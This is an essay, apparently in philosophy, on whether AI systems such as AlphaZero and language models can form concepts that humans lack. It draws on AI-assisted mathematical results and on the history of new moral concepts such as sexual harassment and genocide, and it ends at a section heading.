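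A machine concept that people can learn is not a counterexample to Davidson. Once they learn it, they can name it, and the name becomes part of their language. Until then, their lack of the concept is a local gap of the kind he allows. AlphaZero and a grandmaster differ over which move to play, but they share the board, the pieces, the rules and the aim of winning, and this common ground makes it possible to identify the difference and teach it.

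A teachable concept doesn't support Nagel either, because his claim is about what people could never conceive, not what they haven't thought of yet. Better evidence for Nagel would be a concept that clearly improved a machine's performance but that no one could learn, however well it was taught. Davidson might answer that a direction in a network's activations is not a sentence that anyone holds true, so it was never a candidate for translation. A failure to learn would also be hard to interpret, because a grandmaster who could not learn one of AlphaZero's concepts might, like the child at the chessboard, have every concept the explanation uses but be unable to follow the whole of it.

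## Do systems trained on human text go beyond human concepts?

AlphaZero trained without human games to imitate, using wins as a fixed standard of success. Language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote using concepts they already had, so one might expect the models to end up with only human concepts.

Training a model to predict text does not limit it to human concepts, because text also records patterns that no writer noticed. For example, a finding in one field may be linked to a finding in another, though researchers in the two fields never read each other's work. A model that picked up the link could predict both literatures slightly better. But most of what makes text predictable is what its writers had in mind, so this training favors learning human concepts far more than new ones.

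### Where differences could come from

A system's objective determines which distinctions are useful to it. For example, grouping words that begin with "coff" can help a system predict the next word, but is of little use to a person reading about coffee or coffins.

Whether a system goes beyond human concepts also depends on its data. ESM-2 learned from protein sequences, which people can't read the way they read sentences, and a system given infrared images would be exposed to differences that human eyes can't see. The amount of data matters as well, because someone who sees a few thousand cases in a lifetime may never notice a distinction that shows up only across a million.

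Extra capacity could make a network either more or less likely to form concepts that people lack. A large network can group cases using hundreds of weak cues, too many for a person to keep in mind. But it can also store more cases separately, which reduces its need to group them.

Reinforcement learning against a checker probably gives language models the strongest push beyond human concepts. The model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones the checker accepts. The checker might run tests on a program or verify each step of a proof. Training then no longer rewards the model for writing what a person would have written. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, give the example of AlphaProof, for which DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's methods to formal mathematics. It reached silver-medal standard at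 the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker accepts any correct proof, whether or not it contains a new idea.

### Do capable systems converge?

These differences might matter less as systems improve, because they all have to model the same world. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are approaching a shared model of reality. Huh's team compared which items different networks represent as similar, and found that better language models matched vision models more closely, although the match was far from complete.

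The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI researcher John Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries of it useful to many different kinds of system. For example, the temperature of a gas captures much of the information about its molecules that is relevant at a distance, so very different systems that had to predict the gas would tend to find temperature useful.

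Agreement between language models is weak evidence for either hypothesis, because the models may have learned the same concepts from the same human writing. AlphaZero's rediscovery of human chess concepts is better evidence.

But machines could also converge on a concept that people lack. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry text, and describes a distinctive AI style of drawing on existing knowledge. A shared style doesn't require new concepts, but it shows that machines don't have to converge on human ways of working.

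Hewitt and colleagues reject "automatic convergence," the view that the remaining gap between human and machine understanding will close as models grow. They point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, for reasons people still cannot work out. They also argue that the gap could narrow only while machines were catching up with people. Superhuman machines will probably widen it, because people do not yet know how to do what those machines can do.

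The first of these points shows that models process text in unfamiliar ways, but this may not involve a concept anyone would want to learn. The second assumes that superhuman ability depends on knowledge people lack. Hewitt and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 as an example, but that move was a shoulder hit, a type of move Go players already knew. A machine can surpass people by calculating further or by combining familiar ideas, so the gap in ability could widen while the machine's concepts remained mostly human.

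### A concept that repays its cost

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that current AI systems search and recombine within a vocabulary inherited from their training data. They use the term "vocabulary gap" for the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for later use. They imagine a model that has never learned any mathematics looking at five apples, seven chairs and three people, and say that no current system would form the concept of number by itself and keep it.

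Almost any new symbol can shorten the description of a single case, so Cao and Yang require a new concept to repay its cost across a family of tasks:

(length of the concept's definition) + (total length of the solutions with it) < (total length of the solutions without it)

Suppose there are ten tasks, and the shortest solution a system can find for each takes 100 bits to write down, for a total of 1,000 bits. A new concept takes 150 bits to define but shortens each solution to 60 bits, so the total falls to 150 + 10 × 60 = 750 bits. With only three tasks, the concept would raise the total from 300 bits to 330. With four, it would lower the total from 400 bits to 390. By this criterion, the concept is reusable enough to be worth adding if it shortens the solutions to at least four tasks this much.

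Cao and Yang also require the concept to make some previously unsolvable task solvable. For example, if the system can find solutions only up to 110 bits long, and an eleventh task needs 140 bits without the concept but 90 with it, the concept makes that task solvable.

Cao and Yang treat the solution to an unsolvable task as infinitely long. Taken literally, this makes the first condition trivial once the family includes the eleventh task, because the total without the concept is then infinite. The concept would meet the condition even if its definition took a million bits. The first condition works as intended only for tasks the system could already solve.

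Cao and Yang accept that some programs already invent concepts in a limited sense. DreamCoder solves programming tasks, turns code fragments that recur in its solutions into reusable functions, and uses these functions to solve later tasks. But people supply the tasks, the programming language and the standard of success.

### When data can replace concepts

A concept that helps a person may be of little use to a machine with much more data. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) supports this idea with a model, using the example of a farmer who wants to know how much two fertilisers help crops grow. Without the concept of nitrogen, the farmer has no reason to think the two fertilisers' effects are related. A farmer who knows that both supply nitrogen can apply them together and learn about both from one trial.

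In the model, the farmer divides the uncertainty about the fertilisers into a part that they share and a part on which they differ. If a part has variance λ (a measure of uncertainty) and each trial has noise with variance *s*, then *n* trials of that part remove this much variance:

nλ² / (nλ + s)

Suppose the noise and each fertiliser's effect have a variance of 1, and the two effects have a correlation of 0.8. The shared part then has a variance of 1.8 and the other part has a variance of 0.2, so a farmer who knows about nitrogen tests the shared part first. A farmer who lacks the concept assumes each part has a variance of 1 and divides the trials equally between them. The table gives the average variance removed per fertiliser, out of a possible 1.

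| Trials | With the concept | Without it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | less than 0.001 |

The concept is worth nothing without data, because the farmer uses it to choose better trials. In this example, its value peaks at one trial and then falls. Davies and Sankar prove that it disappears only with infinite data, and people usually have to learn from much less. In the researchers' related field study in Uganda, farmers given both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than those given only data.

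The model describes an ideal statistical reasoner, so applying it to neural networks is an inference. The model suggests that a machine with enough data could perform well without some concepts that people need. It gives less reason to expect the machine to have concepts that people lack, because abundant data reduces the value of new concepts as well as old ones. A machine would still benefit from concepts in unfamiliar situations, where it has little relevant data.

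### Judging a concept before anyone has used it

Even a system that could invent concepts would need a way to choose which ones to keep. Cao and Yang call this second difficulty the verifier gap. Sometimes the standard of success is clear but slow to apply, as when a new drug needs years of clinical trials. It is harder when existing standards can't measure a concept's value because the tasks that would show it can't be stated without the concept. For example, the value of the concepts of entropy and the gene became clear through later theories and experiments. Cao and Yang suggest that AI research may need systems that keep apparently useless concepts long enough for a use to emerge.

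Schut and colleagues could largely avoid the verifier gap because chess has a fixed standard, which ethics lacks. Mathematics falls in between, because a checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that a definition is worth having.

The project First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. Terence Tao reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that at least one of the four systems in the second round gave an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. But the project's organisers say in their report, *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce useful definitions and frameworks, although they consider this work at least as important as proving theorems.

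### New results from old ideas

The AI mathematics of 2026 is a good test of whether current systems invent concepts, because several of the problems had resisted experts for decades. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which states that if a map defined by polynomials is reversible near every point, so that no two nearby inputs give the same output, then it is reversible as a whole. In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample is a map that is reversible near every point but sends three distant points to the same place.

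Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains why the formula at first looked like a miracle. For it to work, 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, but a typical polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

Tao then rebuilds the counterexample from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Most cubics are a product of three different linear factors, L₁L₂L₃. There are therefore three ways to split one into a linear and a quadratic part:

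L₁ × (L₂L₃)  L₂ × (L₁L₃)  L₃ × (L₁L₂)

All three pairs give the same product, so the cubic alone doesn't determine the original pair. But close to any one pair, the operation is reversible if the two parts share no root and have a fixed scale, because after a small change it is still clear which root belongs to the linear part. The rest of the construction restricts the operation to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirms by calculation that one type of slice works, but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why.

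The ingredients are all standard algebra, so the counterexample looks like a new combination of known ideas. The explanation came afterwards, so it doesn't show how Fable found the counterexample. A missing concept is most likely to be in the slice that no one can fully explain, though that slice may only need a better argument.

Other results fit the same pattern. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that an AI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. The model built its counterexample with ideas from algebraic number theory, an existing field. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's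 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof relied on previously hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

The best evidence of something newer comes from a less famous problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that the AI apparently used a method that was new to this type of problem. Tao told the magazine that everyone who had tried the problem had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". The grandmasters may have missed some of AlphaZero's ideas in the same way. But a new method is not necessarily a new concept, and the article describes the AI's contribution as a connection.

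### The Riemann proof

The full Riemann hypothesis was a harder test. In March 2026, Tao said that a problem like it would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that no one had connected before. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics. The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier version of the problem, but it needed some new ideas to make that argument work for ordinary whole numbers.

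Zador compared the breadth of five computer-checked proofs, two found with AI and three found by people. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 of 35 fields of mathematics, and 29% of the links between its steps connect different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five. This fits the view that AI did well by connecting areas that few people know equally well. But five proofs are a small sample, and Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned steps to fields automatically, using the names of files and results.

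The proof could contain a useful new concept that no one has recognised yet. It runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and no one has read it all. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

These results are strong evidence that systems trained on human text can go beyond what people have thought of, on the looser reading of M−H, which counts new connections between existing concepts. They provide almost no evidence on the strict reading, which requires a distinction that people could not build from their own concepts. Tao argues that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people have built and refined over centuries, since these make up the training data. AI could therefore get very far by recombining human concepts.

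New concepts may also arise later, as mathematicians work through machine proofs. Tao describes how mathematicians slowly restate a result in its natural generality and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives a 19th-century example: mathematicians have largely forgotten Niels Abel's original proof, while Évariste Galois's conceptual framework transformed algebra. If a similar framework grew out of an AI proof, it would be hard to say whether the machine or the mathematicians who studied the proof had formed its concepts.

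### Can a machine rediscover homology?

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that AI, despite its successes in research, has not yet independently produced a concept as clear and important as homology. Homology uses algebra to detect holes in shapes. It grew out of a pattern Leonhard Euler noticed in solids with flat faces. If *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for a cube, but not for a shape with a hole through it, such as a picture frame.

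The sphere and the torus (the shape of a ring doughnut), both in the researchers' data, illustrate the problem. The first Betti number, *b*₁, which comes from homology, is 0 for the sphere and 2 for the torus.

| Shape | V | E | F | V − E + F | b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 315 | 939 | 626 | 2 | 0 |
| Torus | 313 | 939 | 626 | 0 | 2 |

In both cases, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − *b*₁. Mathematicians developed the concept of *b*₁ partly to explain why *V* − *E* + *F* varied.

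To test whether a machine could repeat this discovery, the researchers built a system with three main parts. One part proposes formulas, another changes how much weight each shape receives, and an automatic prover rewards statements it can prove. The first part alone never found *b*₁. With the first two parts, 3.2% of the system's statements included *b*₁, and adding the prover raised this to 5.7%. The complete system also produced a statement that related the two concepts correctly.

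This is evidence that trying to prove things can help a machine find useful concepts. But the researchers gave the system a good deal of help by choosing the shapes and supplying the quantities from which a short subtraction gives *b*₁. They could also recognise success because they already knew the concept, so the experiment did not have to close the verifier gap.

Language models mostly failed at a similar task. The researchers gave five models the data for spheres and tori and asked them to find an interesting formula, running each model 60 times with six different prompts. Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 runs, and the other four models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, never did. When a seventh prompt hinted strongly at the answer, Fable 5.2 succeeded in all ten runs and Astra in one. In one failed run, Claude Opus 4.8 found an expression that separated spheres from tori, but interpreted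 it as a fact about neighbouring fractions.

Homology was in the training data of all these models, so they failed to recognise a known concept rather than to invent a new one. The researchers also say the tests were not systematic. Fable 5.2's results suggest the weakness may not last, since Anthropic's earlier models never succeeded without the strong hint.

Cao and Yang are therefore broadly right that current systems have not invented major new concepts on their own, although new combinations of existing concepts have taken mathematics further than many experts expected. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would produce insightful definitions within a few years. Lean proofs already contain definitions written by machines, and mathematicians could test whether any make other theorems shorter to prove. If a definition shortened the proofs of many theorems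 and no existing concept could replace it, that would be good evidence that a machine had formed a new concept.

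## How do people gain new moral concepts, and how new can they be?

People have gained new moral concepts within living memory, and one case is unusually well documented. In the spring of 1975, a group of women in Ithaca, New York, chose the words "sexual harassment" for something they had all experienced at work but never discussed. Philosophers have since used the case to explain what it is to lack a moral concept, but they disagree about how new the concept was.

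### Carmita Wood's resignation

Carmita Wood worked in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University. Clanchy (2023) recounts in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* that she became the first woman to work as an administrative assistant there in 1971. The new job brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and who stood where she could see him and made suggestive movements with a hand in his pocket. Under the strain, she developed chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She applied unsuccessfully to transfer to another department, and resigned in 1974.

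When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left her job. She could not find the words to explain, so she said only that her reasons were "personal". The state refused her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she asked for help from Lin Farley, a journalist who taught a course on women and work at Cornell.

Farley had found little analytical writing on the subject, so the previous autumn she had asked her students to talk about their own jobs, a method the women's movement called consciousness-raising. According to *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005), Farley soon realised that everyone in the class had left or lost a job at least once because of men's behaviour. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, saw the same pattern in Wood's story. Sauvigné later recalled that all the women involved had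 had such an experience, and that "none of us had ever told anyone before".

They decided to hold a speak-out, a meeting where women would describe what had happened to them, and needed a name for the problem to publicise it. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job". In a symposium published by Syndicate, the philosopher Linh Mac explains that "sexual harassment" seemed better because it covered a range of persistent behaviour, some of it subtle. "Coercion", for example, suggests a threat or a demand, so it might leave out a man who keeps brushing against a colleague. According to Blakemore, Farley later told an interviewer that "we all needed to be talking about the same thing".

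The women did not settle on the term at once. In a press release of 3 April 1975, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné wrote mostly about exploitation and used "sexual harassment" only once. They also quoted Wood, who said that "pinching, rubbing, leering" had no place at work and were as intolerable as poor lighting or bad ventilation. She explained the wrong clearly without the new term by treating it as a bad working condition.

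### From a name to a law

About 275 women came to the speak-out on 4 May, and about 20 of them testified. Farley had described the problem in April at a hearing of New York City's Human Rights Commission, according to WFAE's *The Woman Who Popularized The Term 'Sexual Harassment'* (2017). In August, The New York Times reported on the speak-out, giving the issue its first national coverage.

Women had begun suing before the name existed. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts ruled on whether an employer broke the law against sex discrimination when a supervisor punished a woman for refusing his advances. Five decided that it did not. Employers had called the behaviour "bad manners", and judges called it a personal problem, as Wood herself had when the official questioned her.

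Three of the six women who sued were Black. Baker argues that their knowledge of race discrimination helped them see sexual demands at work as discrimination too, and they drew on earlier rulings about racial harassment. Appeals courts began to side with the women in 1977. Women in mining and construction also campaigned against hostile working environments, where colleagues abused or threatened them without demanding anything. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled that the law covered both kinds of harassment.

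The women first felt uneasy, then compared their experiences, saw a common pattern and named it. The name later entered public use and the law, although some of these steps overlapped. Comparing experiences probably did the most to form the concept. One incident could be explained as one man's bad manners, but that explanation became much less plausible once women in many different jobs had described similar incidents. The name made it easier to discuss the pattern with people who had not been at the meetings.

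### The hermeneutical gap

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's case a central example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) explains that societies have a stock of concepts that almost anyone can use and expect others to understand. A hermeneutical gap is a hole in this stock that leaves people unable to make sense of an important part of their experience. Fricker calls it a hermeneutical injustice when the gap exists partly because the people it harms have had less than a fair chance to contribute to the stock. Women in the early 1970s held few of the positions in law, politics, journalism and universities from which people shape shared concepts. The professor also lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but Wood needed it to make sense of what had happened to her.

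Fricker distinguishes between failing to understand an experience and failing to get others to understand it. She treats Wood's case as one extreme, since Wood could not fully understand her experience even herself. A character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* is at the other extreme. He knows that a religious fanatic is stalking him but cannot make the police understand, because their form has no suitable box to tick. Many cases fall in between, where a group has a concept that outsiders lack. Feminists were in this position after 1975, until the concept of sexual harassment spread.

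Critics doubt that Wood was as confused as Fricker suggests. Clanchy notes that if Wood did not understand what had happened to her, it is hard to explain why she took the problem to a feminist group. The claim that she could not make the official understand is much less controversial. Mac adds that women could already describe particular acts with phrases such as "unwanted kisses".

These points suggest that Wood lacked less than Fricker claims. She could describe what the professor did, and her remarks in the press release show that she could condemn it. But she still lacked an important concept, one that connected his behaviour with what happened to other women and made it a matter of employment instead of private life.

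### Genocide and slavery

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who had fled the German invasion, coined the word "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), combining the Greek for a people with the Latin for killing. He had been trying to outlaw the destruction of groups since 1933, when he proposed the crimes of "barbarity" and "vandalism" without success. Lemkin compared historical events rather than his own experiences, as the women in Ithaca had done with theirs. The United Nations adopted a convention against genocide in 1948, only four years after the word appeared.

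Under the Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. The concept therefore differs from murder on a very large scale, since a massacre without that intention is not genocide. Acts committed with that intention can be genocide even if they kill no one, such as preventing births in the group or forcibly moving its children to another one.

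Genocide was also committed before people had a concept of it. The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that the Nazis had invented a new type of crime, but *The Unimagined Good* (Nielsen, 2026) points to earlier cases in Armenia, Namibia and the Caucasus.

An earlier moral insight had much less success. In a sermon in 379, Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in present-day Turkey, gave the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery. The Roman philosopher Seneca had urged owners to treat slaves humanely but had not questioned slavery itself. Gregory argued that human beings are made in God's likeness and that even God does not enslave them, so anyone who claims to own a person claims a power greater than God's.

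Gregory had seen another way of living firsthand. His sister Macrina had persuaded their mother's household to live with its servants and slaves as equals, though most of what we know about her comes from Gregory. His sermon started no movement and did not change the Church's teaching. A generation later, the far more influential theologian Augustine still treated slavery as a consequence of sin and part of the divine order. According to Nielsen, some 1,200 years passed before people rediscovered Gregory's idea and slowly began to act on it.

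### Deepening old concepts

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams holds that moral beliefs improve when people deepen their grasp of concepts they already have, such as justice. *The Idea of Moral Progress* (Moody-Adams, 1999) bases this view partly on how moral insights spread. Reformers have to persuade people who can judge a new claim only with the concepts they have, and who could not understand a claim that depended on a totally new moral concept. Moody-Adams concludes that past societies went wrong because they refused to examine what they were doing, not because they lacked some new moral idea.

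Gregory's case largely supports this view. He relied on a belief about God that his Christian listeners shared, and they already knew what slavery was. They could have followed his argument, so a missing concept is a poor explanation for why they didn't act on it.

The case also shows that an idea can fail to spread even when people have the concepts to understand it. In reply to Moody-Adams, *The dynamics of moral progress* argues that moral progress depends mainly on changes in social and economic conditions and in what people are in a position to know. Gregory preached in a society that had always relied on slaves, while Farley and her colleagues could appeal to a civil rights law that Congress had passed 11 years earlier.

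It is harder to explain the naming of sexual harassment by saying that people stopped refusing to examine familiar practices. Employers and judges may have refused, but the women in Farley's class each had little way of knowing how common her experience was until they compared them.

Moody-Adams's later work allows for such cases. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022), she says that even the best moral thought cannot introduce new moral ideas, only reinterpret ordinary ones. But she also cites the development of the concept of sexual harassment as an example of "language activism". These claims are compatible if the concept was new but the moral idea behind it was not. Sexual harassment is a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates conduct, so its description could be new while its condemnation rested on old ideas about dignity and fair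 treatment.

The concept of genocide is harder to divide in this way. It implies that destroying a group is a wrong beyond those done to each of its members. Someone who condemned every murder might not accept this, so the evaluation seems partly new too. Moody-Adams could reply that people already valued their nations and religions, and that Lemkin showed them what followed from this.

### New concepts in familiar terms

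The philosophers Jinglin Zhou and Yu Yang reply that Moody-Adams overlooks concepts that people can express in familiar terms but cannot reduce to them. They treat a concept as a small theory about a category, a set of beliefs about what belongs in it, why its features go together and how it relates to other categories. On their account, people deepen a concept when they revise its theory, as when they come to think that justice applies to animals, and create a concept when they form a theory for a category that had none.

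Zhou and Yang also count it as progress when people get better at applying a concept. A botany student may know what wild carrots look like but fail to spot them in a field until they become more observant. The #MeToo movement of 2017 similarly revealed many hidden cases of sexual harassment to people who already had the concept. It also changed the concept for some of them, because men's accounts challenged the belief that only women could be victims.

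Zhou and Yang's main examples of new concepts are sexual harassment, marital rape and sexism, which women formed by comparing experiences in consciousness-raising groups. Moody-Adams might object that such concepts only deepen old ones. The concept of patriarchy, for example, might simply be a better understanding of unjust domination. Zhou and Yang reply that a general theory of unjust domination covers such things as unequal power and a lack of legitimacy, but not women's economic dependence or how families and religions make male authority seem natural. They argue that nobody could deduce beliefs about these from the general theory.

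Zhou and Yang also argue that the narrower concept can improve the broader one. Once people recognise that patriarchy can persist without physical violence, they have a reason to stop treating violence as essential to any kind of domination. They compare this with how the iPhone changed people's idea of what a phone is.

The second argument is stronger. Almost any narrow category involves facts that a broader one leaves out, so the first argument would make new moral concepts very easy to create. A detailed study of one kind of injustice might produce one. If learning the narrower concept gives people a reason to revise the broader one, that is better evidence that the narrower concept is new.

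The concept of sexual harassment meets this higher standard. Farley defined the term in 1978 using only familiar words, as unsolicited, non-reciprocal male behaviour that puts a woman's sex role above her function as a worker (quoted in *Sexual harassment*, Gender Equalities at 50). But nobody could have deduced from the concept of discrimination alone that this behaviour was widespread, and recognising the pattern helped to change what courts counted as discrimination. The concept of genocide also meets the standard, because it gave lawyers a reason to treat whole groups as victims of a crime.

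Gregory's condemnation was the most radical moral claim of the three, but it needed the least conceptual novelty. It looks more like the deepening of an old concept. He kept the existing way of grouping people and changed his view of what one person may do to another, by drawing a conclusion from a belief he already held.

### Concepts that change what they describe

Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation*, the subject of the Syndicate symposium, adds that a new moral concept can change the thing it is about. Calling your feelings tempestuous may change how you feel, whereas calling the sea tempestuous doesn't change the sea. Congdon calls a statement that can have this effect an articulation. Like a description, it tries to be faithful to an experience, but it also helps to transform it.

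A woman who learned to call her treatment sexual harassment might stop doubting herself and become angry at the man responsible. She could also do things that would have made little sense before, such as filing a harassment complaint. The concept changed what people expected of one another at work, too. Moody-Adams can accept many of these effects, but she and Congdon disagree about whether the deepest moral concepts stay the same. Congdon thinks even ideas of what it is to live well as a human being can change.

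Congdon accepts that experiences of humiliation and domination can exist before the moral concept that describes them, and can justify using that concept. His view thus avoids the implausible conclusion that Wood suffered no wrong until someone named it. His claim that concepts partly shape moral experience is therefore weaker than the claim that people simply make moral truths.

Mac objects that learning an existing word can change a person just as much as helping to invent one, so it is unclear what a new concept adds. Congdon replies that a new concept can open possibilities for a whole society. This reply fits the concept of sexual harassment well. It also fits genocide, although that concept mostly changed how governments and courts responded. Gregory may have changed his own view of slavery, but he did not change his society. Congdon's account needs the history of laws, economies and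 movements to explain why some articulations spread and others don't.

A concept can also shape people's lives for the worse. The philosopher Kristina Gehrman gives the example of same-sex marriage, which some critics regard as extending an oppressive institution to more people. If these critics were right, society might find out only after many couples had built their lives around it. Congdon accepts that a distorted moral concept can do more harm than an ordinary intellectual mistake, because people may remake their world to fit the concept.

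### Moral primitives

Nielsen describes some moral discoveries as new primitives, meaning basic ideas that other people can build on. He thinks Gregory found a new way of seeing human beings, rather than choosing the best view of slavery available in 379. He also counts the Gospels' instruction to turn the other cheek as a discovery, rather than an option people had already considered and rejected.

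In Nielsen's sense, an idea is primitive if people can use it as a starting point. Sexual harassment and genocide both qualify, since courts and legislators have built on them. Judging by his examples, a primitive idea can have simpler parts, even though the word "primitive" suggests otherwise. He accepts that new moral ideas come partly from existing frameworks, as Gregory's came from scripture.

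Gregory, Nielsen's leading example, fits less well. For more than a thousand years almost no one built on his idea, and most people who reject slavery today do so for other reasons, such as individual freedom. The idea in his sermon could have been a starting point, but there is little sign that later opponents of slavery started from it.

Nielsen also discusses a recent case in which new technology made a new kind of moral act possible. In 1999, after surgeons had made kidney donation easier, the American nurse Joyce Roush gave a kidney to a stranger. Zell Kravinsky, a businessman who had read that about 1 in 4,000 donors die, decided in 2003 to do the same. He argued that if a stranger would otherwise die, refusing to donate means valuing your own life 4,000 times as much as theirs. The argument uses only familiar ideas and simple arithmetic, but its conclusion horrified his family. People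 still disagree about whether such a donation is a duty, admirable but optional, or a mistake.

### The limit on novelty

Zhou and Yang agree with Moody-Adams that a moral concept with no connection to existing ones would be unintelligible. This fits Davidson's view that we can make sense of only local gaps between languages. The three cases are consistent with this limit, since people could explain each idea in words they already had.

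But history is a poor test of how new a moral concept can be. If someone had once held a moral concept unconnected to any that other people had, nobody would have recognised it as moral or recorded it as such, so we would find no examples whether or not any had existed.

The limit also depends on which concepts people already have. A judge in 1900 would have struggled to see a hostile working environment as a form of discrimination, because the law did not yet treat discrimination at work as a wrong. By 1986, judges were used to cases about racial discrimination, then racial harassment, then sexual demands by supervisors. Each step was small enough to explain in terms of the ones before it. A moral concept that one generation cannot understand may make sense to a later one that has learned the concepts in between.

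## Could a trained system form a moral concept that people lack?

The main reason to think that a machine could form a new moral concept is an analogy with games and mathematics:

1. Trained systems form useful concepts that people lack in some areas where they outperform people.
2. Moral judgement has the kind of structure that such systems can learn.
3. A trained system could become better than people at moral judgement.
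4. A trained system could therefore form a moral concept that people lack.

The evidence from chess, Go and mathematics supports the opening premise only if new combinations of familiar ideas count as new concepts. This weakens the argument less than one might expect, because sexual harassment and genocide were once new concepts too, even though people could explain them in familiar words.

A more serious problem is that a system can outperform people without any new concept, as a chess program does when it calculates further ahead. A system that knew more facts, remembered all its earlier judgements and never got tired might judge moral cases better than people while using only human concepts. The conclusion follows only if the system judges better because it draws a distinction that people miss.

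In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) uses a similar analogy to ask when an AI would have its own ethics. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers credited its computing power and the rules its designers had supplied. AlphaGo, by contrast, seemed to have real insight into Go because it found strategies that professionals went on to study. Lu argues that we could likewise credit an AI with its own ethics if it developed moral principles that nobody had given it and that people could learn from. Lu doesn't claim that the analogy is a proof. Go players could see that AlphaGo's strategies won games, but Lu leaves open how people would check a moral insight.

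### Moral judgement as learned structure

Children learn most of their grammar from hearing people talk, with few explicit lessons. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Railton (2020) argues that they learn much of ethics in a similar way. Infants try to predict what the people around them will do, which leads them to model those people's goals, beliefs and intentions. These models also help them tell an accident from an attack. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, so children don't simply copy adults' values. Railton suggests that artificial systems could learn ethics by finding hidden structure in human interaction, much as language models find grammar in text.

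Railton looked for this structure by polling students in large ethics lectures over several years. In each case, a runaway trolley would kill five workers unless someone acted in a way that killed one other person. Students said whether someone in that position should act, then whether they would trust a roommate more or less for having acted that way.

| Case | Action | Students' judgement | Trust in the roommate |
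|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Send the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker | About 80% in favour | Mostly unchanged |
| Loop | Send it onto a looping track, where one worker's body stops it | About 80% in favour | Mostly unchanged |
| Wave | Wave the five off the track, which also leads another man onto it | 70–90% in favour | Mostly unchanged |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley | About 75% against | Mostly lower |
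| Beckon | Beckon a large man onto the track to stop the trolley | 60–70% against | Mostly lower |

The results count against two common explanations of why people accept Switch but reject Footbridge. One is that people object to using the victim as a means of saving the others, but most students accepted Loop, where the victim's body stops the trolley. The other is that people recoil from physical force, but most students rejected Beckon, which involves none. Railton suggests that the students were partly judging what kind of person would do such a thing.

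Railton calls the polls only suggestive, because they were not controlled experiments. But researchers have found the difference in how people judge Switch and Footbridge in many populations, and it has lasted for decades. Other moral judgements change quickly. The share of Railton's students who would program a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger to save five pedestrians rose from 35% to 65% in a few years.

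The polls are reasonable evidence that people's moral judgements follow patterns they struggle to explain, but much weaker evidence that a system could find a concept people lack. Students who sort new cases the same way already have the grouping, even if they can't describe it. A linguist who works out a rule of English grammar tells English speakers something about their language, but they were already following the rule. Similarly, a system that learned the structure of human moral judgement perfectly would judge cases as people do. To improve on human judgement, it would need some way to tell whether a departure from it was an improvement or a mistake.

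### The missing score

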